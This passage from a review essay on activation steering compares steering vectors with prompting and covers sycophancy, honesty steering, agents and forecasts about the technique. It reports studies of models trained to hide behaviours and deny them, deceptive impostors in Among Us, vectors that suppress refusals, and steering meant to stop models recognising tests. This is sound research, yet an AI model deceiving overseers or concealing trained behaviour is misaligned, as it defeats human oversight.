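| LoRA (trained addition to weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
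| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained on example responses | 0.026 | 0.912 |

The difference of means, the ordinary contrastive vector, had the best detection score but about a quarter of prompting's steering score. The linear probe detected concepts equally well and steered even worse. Accurate probes were also a poor guide to control in Heist and Sokoban, and few other findings from small agents hold so clearly in language models.

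The order of the steering scores suggests that using fixed vectors limits steering more than editing activations does. LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning, also edits activations, but its edit depends on what the activations already are. Training a fixed vector on example responses gave the lowest score of all, so optimising for the output doesn't guarantee success, although the gridworld results might have raised hopes that it would. For every method with a coefficient, raising the coefficient made the answers follow the request less well.

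Activation Addition reduced toxic language better than prompting did in one of the tests that Turner and colleagues added when they revised their paper. The steering vector lowered OPT's toxicity from 0.134 without intervention to 0.112, while a prompt raised it to 0.200. Unlike the Gemma models, OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, which may explain much of the difference between the two comparisons.

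A later method narrows the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train a vector on pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added, training raises the probability of the response that has the concept relative to the one that lacks it. To suppress the concept, they remove whatever part of the activations points along the vector *w*:

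h′ = h − (w / ‖w‖²) · max(0, h·w)

This is nearly the opposite of the edit that Taufeeque and colleagues used in Sokoban, which raised a score to a target instead of lowering it to zero. Varying the coefficient at random during training also makes the training more stable. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights, the method outperformed earlier ones trained only to imitate the example responses, and came much closer to prompting without overtaking it. When used to suppress a concept, it withstood adversarial prompts that got round a written instruction. A 2026 comparison of 23 methods by Yang and colleagues also found that prompting did better once side effects were counted. On this evidence, prompting remains the better way to put a concept into an answer, while steering has a stronger case where a user may try to talk the model out of its instructions.

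Small policies take no instructions, so the nearest comparison available for them is with fine-tuning, which steering almost matched in the gridworld.

### Flattery and correct agreement

Most evaluations of steering vectors meant to reduce sycophancy check whether the model agrees less often with a user's mistaken opinions. A vector that made the model disagree with everything would pass. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore tests both sides of each topic. For example, the user says in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats. In another pair of conversations, the user says in one that the Earth is flat and in the other that it is round.

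Buchan tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 25 topics, using a prompt that cast the model as a friend having a casual chat. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, which Buchan classed as sycophantic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, which could have looked like sycophancy if Buchan had tested only that side. But it usually disagreed with the opposite claim, so it had a stable preference.

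The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. At a coefficient of 2, it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by nearly nine-tenths, from a baseline of 93%. It also made the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round and that the moon landing happened. Buchan reports that reduction as 14% in one analysis and 20% in another, from a baseline of about 96%. A random vector, tested on a subset of the items, did not produce a similar pattern.

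The vector is clearly not specific to sycophancy, though its effect on flattery was several times larger. Buchan finds this puzzling because the model agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often beforehand. Buchan took only twenty samples of each, however, which may have been too few to show a difference. Suppose the chance of agreement is 97% for "cats are better" and 99.99% for "the Earth is round". Twenty samples of each will usually look alike, but on the log-odds scale, where a push of constant size has a constant effect, the two are at 3.5 and 9.2. A push of −5 lowers the first chance to 18% and the second only to 98.5%. Buchan mentions a similar idea, that the test may measure how shallow the model's agreement is.

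Buchan also compares the activations for flattery and factual agreement and finds that they vary along largely different directions, while the steering vector overlaps about equally with both. Buchan takes this to mean that the model distinguishes the two internally, but steering with this vector can't make use of the distinction. However, the activations could differ because of the topics, since the flattery items concern pets and hot drinks and the factual ones concern vaccines and the shape of the Earth. Buchan's comparison with random divisions of the same data doesn't rule this out.

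The prompt had a large effect. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering, and with a prompt that cast the model as an expert it fell to 2%. Under the neutral prompt, the vector reduced agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%, even at half the earlier coefficient. Buchan argues that the casual prompt had protected factual agreement, since the drop there was only 3% at the same coefficient. That is less certain, because agreement with correct statements was 78% in another of Buchan's experiments with the casual prompt and the same coefficient. In a Mistral model, the vector reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which was too little to test whether its effect was specific to sycophancy.

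Small-agent studies have mostly checked that a steered agent stays competent, for example that the mouse still walks sensibly or that every box reaches a target. They seldom checked whether an edit also disturbed a similar behaviour that should have been unaffected. The maze has only one object to seek, so it offers little opportunity for such a test. Heist has four, so a researcher could test whether an edit that stops the agent fetching the blue key also makes it less likely to fetch the green one. It might well do so, since the same channels responded to all four objects.

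### Concepts that don't lie along a line

A fixed steering vector suits a concept that the model represents as the same direction on every input. Tan and colleagues point out that success on familiar inputs is weak evidence of this, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. The direction must also work on inputs far from the familiar ones, which they partly test by changing the prompts.

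Suppose instead that a model represents a user's opinion along half a circle, with strong disagreement at (−1, 0), neutrality at (0, 1) and strong agreement at (1, 0). The contrastive vector from strong disagreement to strong agreement is (2, 0). Adding this vector to strong disagreement gives strong agreement, as intended. Adding half of it to strong disagreement gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any opinion on the scale. Adding the full vector to neutrality gives (2, 1), well outside the curve. In the last two cases, the later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training, and the text may become incoherent or change in unintended ways.

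An edit that followed the curve would rotate the activations:

h′ = (h₁ cos φ + h₂ sin φ, −h₁ sin φ + h₂ cos φ)

With φ = 90°, strong disagreement becomes neutrality and neutrality becomes strong agreement. These shifts change the activations differently, so adding a single vector could not produce both. Producing both requires multiplication as well as addition. The quadrotor policies also needed both operations to keep formation safely. Braun and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would hold for methods that multiply the activations by a matrix.

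Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line approximates the behaviour poorly. Low agreement between training pairs could reflect a curve, but it could also come from noisy pairs or, as Tan and colleagues suggest, from a dataset that mixes several behaviours the model treats separately. To show that a curve is responsible, one would have to find that the differences between pairs change direction systematically along the concept.

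The cheese in the maze is a clearer example than any of these datasets. The channels that track it are laid out like a map, so cheese in widely separated places raises activations at different points of the grid. If *n* such positions are treated as *n* directions at right angles, each with a difference of length 1, the average difference has length 1/√n. With 16 positions, each difference is four times as long as the average, about the ratio that Braun found on the least steerable datasets. If the maze team had averaged over mazes with the cheese in many places, as Contrastive Activation Addition would, instead of using one maze at a time, they might have found a much weaker vector.

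Writing a false location into channel 55 in effect steered the network along the curved surface of possible cheese positions. The Sokoban edits worked similarly, adding the same 32 numbers at whichever square the researchers chose. Both were possible because convolutional networks keep the layout of the board in their activations, where a person can see it. Researchers have no comparable way to see where a language model's current conversation lies on a curve for sycophancy, or which direction along that curve leads to honest disagreement.

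## Steering in larger models and in language-model agents

Most of the controlled tests used models with fewer than 15 billion weights and gave them one question at a time. Developers would want to steer larger models during long conversations or tool use. The maze experiments offer no direct evidence on either condition, because all 15 mouse networks were the same size and moved through mazes like those from their training. A larger model could resist steering because it computes the same answer in several ways, or because it detects errors in its output. It could also stay just as steerable while simpler alternatives to steering improve, as happened at Google DeepMind.

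### A trained vector on two versions of Gemini

Turner and Kurzeja wanted to make Gemini 1.5, a family of Google models from 2024, more truthful. Contrastive addition had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that this success did not transfer to 1.5. They therefore used BiDPO, which trains a steering vector so that adding it makes the right answer to a question more probable and a wrong answer less probable, while subtracting it does the reverse.

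The vector was trained on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and evaluated on another 256. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, it raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 percentage points. Multi-shot prompting, which puts the same training questions and their answers into the prompt, raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 78.8%. LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, raised it by 17.8 points. Even one training step on a single question could add more than 10 points. A team inside Google that tried the steered models strongly preferred them to models with a system prompt.

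Google then updated the models. On the second version the vector reached 92.6%, 17.6 points above the unsteered model, but multi-shot prompting reached 95% and LoRA did at least as well. The vector's effect had not shrunk. Turner and Kurzeja's explanation is that the new version was much better at following instructions and at learning from examples in its prompt. They say that, in hindsight, the first version had been unusually poor at this.

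The gap between 92.6% and 95% is about six questions out of 256, which is too small to establish that prompting is better. But prompting needs no access to activations, so there is no reason to train a vector if the two perform equally well. The internal team came to strongly prefer the system prompt.

Several other encouraging results disappeared. When Flash answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, a judge model had preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones 56.6% of the time. With the second version, steering made such answers slightly worse, and the researchers' blind ratings confirmed this. Training on a single question no longer helped.

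The most important loss was the evidence that the improvement transferred to another benchmark. The TruthfulQA vector had appeared to raise accuracy from 25% to 56% on one part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a made-up answer. The team then discovered that their copy of the data had the right and wrong answers swapped. If each question had two options, accuracy had actually fallen from 75% to 44%. Turner and Kurzeja say that the vectors at best preserved performance on HaluEval. They also came to regard TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions as a poor test, since a vector might raise the score by making the model look for simple patterns in the options.

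The project is weak evidence that model size prevents steering, because the vector changed TruthfulQA scores about as much in the second version as in the first. It is better evidence that steering has to compete with improvements in prompting. Prompting also beat steering vectors in AxBench, and it should improve whenever models get better at following instructions. The maze experiments could not have revealed this competition.

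### False answers in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, gives more direct evidence about model size. Its author used Claude to run a sweep over Gemma 3 models of different sizes, asking each what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence that called the caracara one or the other. At each steering coefficient, the sweep recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the model did on five simple Python problems.

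A useful coefficient has to be large enough to produce "owl" and small enough to leave the coding score mostly intact. The range of useful coefficients narrowed as the models grew. No coefficient worked in the larger models, because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author repeated the test in the three smaller models with a question about geography and another about planets, and the range again narrowed with model size.

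Three questions and five programming problems are very little data, and the sweep used only the simplest kind of steering for an unusual target, planting a false fact. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits spread over more layers, so a simple vector can't override them. That would make it harder to plant a false fact, but not necessarily to change a model's tone or honesty. The author expects false facts to be especially hard targets and worries more about the trend across sizes than about the failures themselves.

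The vector may also have been poorly suited to the task. Subtracting "hawk" does not specifically weaken "falcon", the answer that the vector had to displace. The activations also come from the word "owl" itself, after that word has been chosen. The gridworld contrast failed for much the same reason, because it captured where the policy had gone instead of what made it turn. The problem is less severe here because the activations at least encode the word, but a vector trained to raise the probability of "owl" just before the answer would be a fairer test of the larger models.

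Several replies argued that steering methods can improve along with models. One commenter suggested that larger models may represent concepts in more complicated shapes, and that simple addition pushes activations off them. Another had steered Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, using a different method based on the structure of the weights, and saw no clear limit from size. The author accepted that better methods might work, but pointed out that safety would then depend on someone continuing to find them. The post is mainly concerned with using steering to stop models from recognising that they are being tested, and the author mentions in passing that more elaborate edits seem to work on the latest Claude models.

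### Models that correct themselves while steered

A model could also undo the steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) looked for this in five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They gave each model 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and added a vector for an unrelated topic at every token it generated. For each vector, they chose a coefficient at which first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

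In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions, which were the topic of the steering vector. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75, although it still contained a stray reference to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted explicitly in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those, which gives a recovery rate of 3.8%. Each of the other four models recovered in less than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 answers generated without steering contained a restart, so the steering vectors evidently caused the restarts. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of sparse autoencoder features gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%.

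The comparison suggests that larger models resist steering more, but it can't establish this. Gemma-2-27B is three times the size of Gemma-2-9B and also recovered in less than 1% of answers, and the sample includes only one 70-billion-weight model. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B relatively early, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% in the others. They chose that layer partly because recovery was easier to see there, and they suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to correct it. However, they cite independent evidence for an effect of size from Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that contrastive addition became less effective in larger Llama 2 models.

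A model doesn't seem to need to detect steering to recover from it, because irrelevant text alone can trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings that steering had produced and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering on. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering, so steering also makes correction harder.

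It is less clear why the model stays on topic after the restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model ordinary on-topic text to continue, the continuation scored 30.4 for relevance, compared with 8.7 without that text. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement, and that something else also helps the model stay on topic. But they count a recovery only if the later attempt scores higher than the first, so they partly selected these episodes for good later text. They did not select the comparison continuations in a similar way, and this difference may account for some of the unexplained half.

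The Sokoban agent also undid edits, but it returned to its short route only after the editing stopped. Llama sometimes recovered while the steering vector was still being applied. This was possible because everything a language model writes becomes part of its next input, so a steered answer gives it evidence of its mistake. The mouse has no comparable evidence, because nothing in the maze shows that it has just walked past the cheese.

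Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such recovery helps against an attacker's steering vector but would undermine a developer's. For now it is a small obstacle to steering, since about 85% of steered answers showed no successful restart even with that instruction. Total recovery may be higher, because the measure leaves out answers that drift back to the topic without announcing it. The result also concerns blatant distractions. The team excluded abstract vectors because models have difficulty recognising their effects as abnormal, and honesty is an abstract target of this kind.

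### Honesty at 27 and 70 billion weights

The same Llama-3.3-70B was quite steerable towards honesty. In April 2026, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested it and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The system prompt ended by telling the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The team collected answers under both instructions, averaged the activations over each answer, and trained a linear probe to separate the two groups. The probe's direction was close to the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

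They compared three ways of using this direction. Let v̂ be the direction scaled to length 1, ρ the projection of a token's activations onto it, and *m* the boundary between dishonest and honest. The uniform edit adds the same multiple of v̂ to every token. The other two edits change only tokens with ρ < *m*:

target edit: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂

mirror edit: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

The target edit moves every such token to the same value *s*, much like the Sokoban edit that raised probe scores to a fixed level. The mirror edit moves a token further the more dishonest it looks. Suppose the boundary is 0, *s* is 20 and α is 4. A strongly dishonest token at −3 moves to 20 under the target edit and 21 under the mirror edit. A token at −0.1, just past the boundary, also moves to 20 under the target edit, but only to 0.7 under the mirror edit.

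The difference matters because ordinary text, with nothing dishonest in it, tends to lie near or below the boundary in Llama. The target edit therefore disturbs it badly, as the results for Llama show:

| Edit | Honesty on MASK | Crewmates' wins in Among Us | MMLU accuracy | Preferred to unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 49% | 82.2% | 50% (by definition) |
| Uniform | 77.1% | not reported | about 69% | 9% |
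| Target | 81.2% | 95% | 65.8% | 9% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | 80% | 78.9% | 42% |

MASK measures whether a model contradicts its beliefs when pressured to lie, and MMLU tests broad knowledge. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's responses on ordinary requests.

In the game Among Us, two impostors must deceive their crewmates to win. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, the crewmates won far more often. The researchers attribute this to honesty, arguing that the target and mirror edits cause no measurable loss of ability. Their own results contradict this for the target edit on Llama. The steered model lost nine out of ten comparisons with its unsteered self, so it may simply have been a worse impostor. The rise in the crewmates' win rate to 80% under the mirror edit is much better evidence that honesty made the difference.

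In two further tests, the team applied the vector from the original Llama to copies that had received additional training. In AuditBench, models are trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it, and an investigating agent tries to identify it. The investigator succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases with the honesty vector and in 42% to 44% without steering. The other test used a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had also become misaligned in unrelated conversations. Steering raised its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target edit and 74.6% with the mirror edit, both above the original model's 56.3%. The mirror edit only partly reversed the wider misalignment, lowering the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8%, compared with 0 before fine-tuning.

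One honesty vector worked in a question-and-answer test, a multiplayer game and several retrained models, which is broader transfer than any small-agent experiment attempted. The cheese vector stopped working if the cheese moved more than a few squares. The MASK and Among Us improvements also appeared in Qwen, so steering does not fail in general at this size, though both models are still well behind the strongest current ones. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* gives about 60% confidence that such vectors survive realistic fine-tuning, and about 40% that the method can run continuously without adjustment for each deployment.

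On the original scenarios with the dishonest instruction, Qwen scored 31 out of 100 for honesty without steering. The uniform edit raised this to 80 when the team applied it to every token, but only to 45 when they steered just the answer. The other two edits showed the same pattern. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. Much of the effect on these scenarios may then resemble the perceptual account of the cheese vector, with the model responding as though the instruction were weaker or absent. This explanation can't account for the AuditBench result, where the tendency to conceal comes from training.

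Steering was also less effective than a truthful instruction. In Llama, replacing the dishonest instruction with the honest one gave a score of about 93, while steering against the dishonest instruction gave 62 to 77. The argument for steering is that a developer may not control the prompt or be able to rely on the model to obey it. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* makes this argument about deceptive models, since asking them to be honest might not be enough.

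The best layer was about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen, so each model needed its own search, as each small agent had.

### The same coefficient in chat and with tools

Researchers usually choose a steering vector's coefficient by testing the vector in chat, but the model may then work as an agent, in a loop where it reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (July 2026), Pinto measured how the vector's effect differs between the two settings. Pinto tested six models with 3 to 12 billion weights, using vectors that either induce or suppress refusal. Each vector was applied at a range of coefficients in both settings, with simulated tools in the agent setting. Pinto then divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat.

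A ratio above 1 means that the vector works better in the agent. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others:

| Model and purpose of vector | Agent effect ÷ chat effect, from low to high coefficients | Coefficient for half the full effect, in chat | Same, in agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 0.07 to 1.11 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
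| OLMo-2-7B, suppress refusal | 3.88 to 0.59 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 2.01 to 0.91 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress refusal | 2.61 to 0.87 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 10.05 to 0.84 | 33.0 | 20.6 |

The last vector appears ten times as strong in the agent as in the chat model at a low coefficient but slightly weaker at a high one, so testing only one coefficient can be misleading. The last two columns are more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, the agent needed a much smaller coefficient than the chat model to reach half of the full effect, while in Llama it needed a somewhat larger one. Llama is the only model in which the agent needed a larger coefficient, and the difference is no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for excluding high coefficients.

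The vectors still worked in the agent, so the failure was more in calibration than in transfer. Even so, a coefficient that is safe in chat might suppress far more refusals once the same model has tools.

### Household tasks as a game

The closest language-model equivalent of a maze policy is an agent that plays a text game. In ALFWorld, the agent reads descriptions of a simulated house and types commands such as "go to kitchen" or "pick up mug" to complete a task. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) steered three models in ALFWorld with vectors made from the models' own earlier attempts.

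Each model attempted every training task 16 times, and the system computed two kinds of contrast from the model's activations. The first subtracts the activations at the end of a failed attempt from those at the end of a successful one. The second uses a single failed attempt and subtracts the average activations over repeated or invalid steps from the average over sensible steps. For a new task, the system finds the eight most similar past tasks, pools their contrasts and extracts the main direction. It adds this vector at three layers for every token, with a smaller coefficient wherever the edit would change the next-token probabilities too much.

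| Help given to the agent | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 30.6% | 39.6% |
| One contrastive vector for all tasks | 23.9% | 26.9% | 47.0% |
| Vector from similar tasks | 31.3% | 40.3% | 56.7% |
| Written step-by-step workflows | 32.8% | 53.0% | 62.7% |
| Vector from similar tasks and workflows | 38.8% | 61.2% | 66.4% |

The figures are the share of ALFWorld tasks completed. Each corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 134, so the smaller differences amount to only a few tasks. The vector from similar tasks improved results for every model, and adding it to written workflows also helped. Workflows alone did better than the vector alone in all three models.

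Using a single contrastive vector for all tasks helped one of the three models in ALFWorld, but it cut the scores of all three by at least 40% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor performance to averaging over tasks that need different skills. But their own method also adapts the coefficient from token to token, so choosing similar tasks may not explain all of the improvement.

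The contrast between successful and failed attempts resembles the one that didn't work in the gridworld, but it may work better here because a language model's input includes the whole attempt. Its activations at the end can reflect how the attempt went, including whether the agent searched systematically or repeated itself, while the gridworld policy's activations depend only on its current square. A vector that discourages repetition can also help at almost any point in a game, so it doesn't need to detect when the agent faces a choice.

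Zhao and colleagues also tested their agents in BabyAI, a gridworld described in text, which is closer still to the environments of the small policies. The vector from similar tasks produced only small gains there, raising the average reward from 27.0 to 31.9 in MiniCPM3-4B, from 18.8 to 19.0 in Qwen3-4B and from 11.7 to 14.3 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, a linear classifier could separate the activations of successful and failed attempts with more than 99% accuracy in both BabyAI and ALFWorld, yet steering added 0.3 points in BabyAI and nearly 10 in ALFWorld. The Heist and Sokoban results showed the same gap between what can be read from activations and what steering can control.

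These vectors make an agent better at a task it is already attempting, whereas steering the mouse was meant to make it ignore its cheese. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) comes somewhat closer to changing how an agent behaves. In its experiments, a language model chooses repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, and tends to settle on one too early, even when the options are indistinguishable. The steering acts on the agent's uncertainty about its choice, but neither this method nor the ALFWorld one changes the agent's objective. An ALFWorld agent receives its goal as text, so anyone can give it a different goal by editing that text. The mouse's attraction to cheese came from training, and no instruction could have removed it.

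## Forecasts made from the maze results and how they turned out

In early 2023, when there was little evidence on steering language models, Turner forecast that vectors like the cheese vector would work on them. The maze team called the idea the algebraic value-editing conjecture, which was that simple techniques can deeply change a range of a model's safety-relevant properties without retraining. Their example was a niceness vector, made by contrasting prompts that invite nice and not-nice replies.

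### Three credences and their revisions

Turner was ambivalent about strong versions of the conjecture. The probabilities he published are for three narrower claims about the technique:

| Claim | Early in the project | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as an earlier, optimised edit that hid buzzsaws from a game-playing agent | 70% | 40% | 60% |
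| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values without gradient updates | 60% | 35% | 65% |

Turner lowered the first and third on 4 March because a few other vectors had failed on the maze agent. He lowered the second because he realised that the buzzsaw moves around the agent's view, whereas the cheese stays in place. Five days later he raised all three, citing additional results and, for language models, related work he had since learned about. In his follow-up post, Turner tells readers that they now have the evidence he had when he wrote these numbers, so the additional results were probably the top-right vector and its composition with the cheese vector.

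The claim about language models is much weaker than the conjecture. One quick change to one value would satisfy it, and Turner wrote at the time that whether the method would work "well or deeply or reliably" was a separate question. What counts as a value is also unclear. A reader later objected that nobody knows what a model's values are, and Turner dropped the term "algebraic value editing" for that reason. *ActAdd: Steering Language Models without Optimization* replaced it with "activation addition" and described the old name as "more theory-laden". The claim came true within the year if shifting a chat model towards flattery or refusal counts as changing a value, since Panickssery and colleagues did this in Llama 2 with averaged contrasts. The later evidence is mixed on whether steering can change a value in the stronger sense of something that guides the model across very different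 situations.

There doesn't seem to be a published test on Atari agents. The nearest evidence, from other games, suggests that 80% was too high for contrastive vectors. They did badly on the Heist agent and failed in the small gridworld, although the gridworld failure resulted from how the researchers built the contrast. But the forecast doesn't specify how many games or behaviours the technique had to work on, so one success in one Atari game might have been enough.

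### How much of the update came from the maze

To measure how far evidence moves a forecast, one converts the probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). Turner's move from 35% to 65% on language models is then

0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54 before, and 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 after

so his odds rose by a factor of about 3.4. Taken at face value, the new evidence was 3.4 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. But that evidence included related work as well as maze results. If the two were independent, given whether the claim was true, their factors multiply:

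3.4 = (factor from the maze) × (factor from related work)

Turner didn't say how much of the 3.4-fold increase in his odds came from the maze results and how much from the related work. If the related work alone would have doubled his odds, the maze results contributed a factor of 1.7, which would have raised his probability from 35% to only about 48%. The maze results can account for the whole increase only if the related work didn't change his estimate.

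Turner cited no related work for his Atari forecast, which makes it a useful comparison. His odds rose from 0.43 to 4, a factor of 9.3. The same maze results therefore raised his odds much more for another game-playing agent than for language models, which is sensible. His revisions on 4 March don't fit this pattern. In response to the failed vectors, he divided his odds by 2.3 for Atari agents and by 2.8 for language models, a slightly larger cut for the kind of network less like the maze agent. These were quick, rounded guesses, too rough to support a theory of transfer.

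Over the whole period, Turner's forecast for language models rose only from 60% to 65%, which multiplied the odds by 1.2. He already had most of his confidence once he had seen the cheese vector work in a few mazes. He published no probability from before then, so nobody can calculate how much the cheese vector changed his forecast. It multiplied his odds by 2.25 if he would have said 40% beforehand, but by only 1.2 if he would have said 55%.

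### What readers expected

At the end of the follow-up post, Turner asked readers for their own probabilities. Three sets of answers appeared in the comments:

| Question | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one vector works in language models | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| The technique works better in larger models, all else equal | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| If edits work well, they also compose | 70% | 80% | 60% |
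| If edits work at all, they are hard to make without substantially degrading abilities | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The team will claim a vector for truth-telling | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| ... for love | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| ... for accepting death | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| ... for speaking French | 85% | 80% | 95% |

The team had already done a preliminary investigation of GPT-2 when it asked for predictions, though Turner told readers not to infer anything from that. The team also planned to resolve the first four questions by its own qualitative judgement. Reader 2 pointed out that people were therefore predicting how Turner would rule rather than how the technique would perform.

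Steering vectors for love and weddings worked in GPT-2-XL, and many others have worked since. Reader 1 had worried that attention, which the maze network lacks, might break the method, but it didn't.

It is less clear whether larger models are easier to steer, and early results were mixed. The team reported informally that the technique worked about as well on Vicuna-13B as on GPT-2-XL, or slightly better, while GPT-J-6B, which lies between them in size, was harder to steer. In *Steering Llama-2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, Turner (2024) reported that a vector against made-up answers seemed very helpful in the 7-billion-parameter model but gave confusing results in the 13-billion-parameter one. Later evidence on simple contrasts, including the Gemma sweep, mostly suggests weaker effects in larger models, so "no" is the better answer for the technique Turner had in mind. But "all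 else equal" is hard to satisfy because the best layer and coefficient differ between models, and more elaborate edits still worked on honesty at 70 billion parameters.

The GPT-2 experiments had one modest success in combining vectors. The team added the love vector at layer 6 and a wedding vector at layer 15, and the model became more loving on one prompt and more likely to mention weddings on another. The team's summary was that this "works sometimes". Whether that makes edits "composable" depends on how many pairs have to work and how much of each effect has to survive, and the forecast question specified neither.

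Reader 1 complained that the question about abilities needed benchmarks and thresholds, and the later results support this. The wedding vector barely affected general knowledge, and Turner's Llama 2 post reports only slightly lower MMLU scores. By that standard, it was not hard to make edits safely, and the two readers who said 25% forecast well. But those tests used moderate coefficients and measured general ability. Researchers often found damage when they tested related behaviours or how well the model follows a request.

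### Scoring the readers

The last four questions are the easiest to score because they concern only what the team would claim. The team claimed a love vector and presented a vector made from "Want to die" minus "Want to stay alive", which turned a passage about never wanting to die into one that accepts death as part of life. It claimed no truth-telling vector in that work, and it failed to find a French vector after trying for about an hour. A reader later got GPT-2-small to produce something resembling French by adding 56 vectors at once, but the result made little sense. All three readers were wrong about French, which was their most confident answer or tied for it.

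The Brier score measures this kind of accuracy:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Want to die" counts as accepting death | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| It doesn't count | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

There were so few questions that the ranking reverses depending on whether the vector counts, which is debatable. If it counts, all three readers did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, and Reader 2 did worst. If it doesn't, Reader 2 did best by a wide margin.

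The readers' reasons have held up better than their numerical forecasts. Reader 1 thought truth-telling would be harder than the other targets because vectors against fiction or conspiracy theories, though possible to find, wouldn't prevent falsehoods that had other causes. The Gemini project had a similar result when its truthfulness vector failed to improve a second benchmark. Reader 3 suspected that a niceness vector might exist only at the layer where the model decides whether to be nice, and most steering work since then has had to search for a suitable layer.

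### Whether language models had already been steered

Subramani and colleagues published steering vectors for GPT-2 in 2022 and coined the term, so Turner's 2024 statement that his forecast came "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors" is wrong as worded. For a given sentence, they used gradient descent to find a vector that made the model produce that sentence when added to its activations. They could also change a sentence's style by adding and subtracting differences between such vectors, which is very close to the arithmetic in the conjecture.

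Turner knew about this work when the forecast appeared, since the first maze post cites it. The post also cites Li and colleagues, who had edited the activations of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves from the board game, to change which move it predicted next. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that Subramani and colleagues, and Hernandez and colleagues in 2023, had already learned steering vectors through optimisation. They claim as new only that their method avoids optimisation by computing the vector from the activations for ordinary prompts.

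Turner has a much more plausible claim to priority on a narrower point. He predicted that plain subtraction would be enough to steer language models before his team had shown it. His forecast specified "without any gradient updates", whereas the vectors of Subramani and colleagues needed gradients. This matters in practice because subtracting two sets of activations takes minutes and needs no training run. But after the earlier work, the main uncertainty was whether raw activations would work in place of optimised vectors, and the maze results were evidence on that point. Predicting that they would was a much smaller step than predicting that language models could be steered at all.

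### Turner's claim of credit

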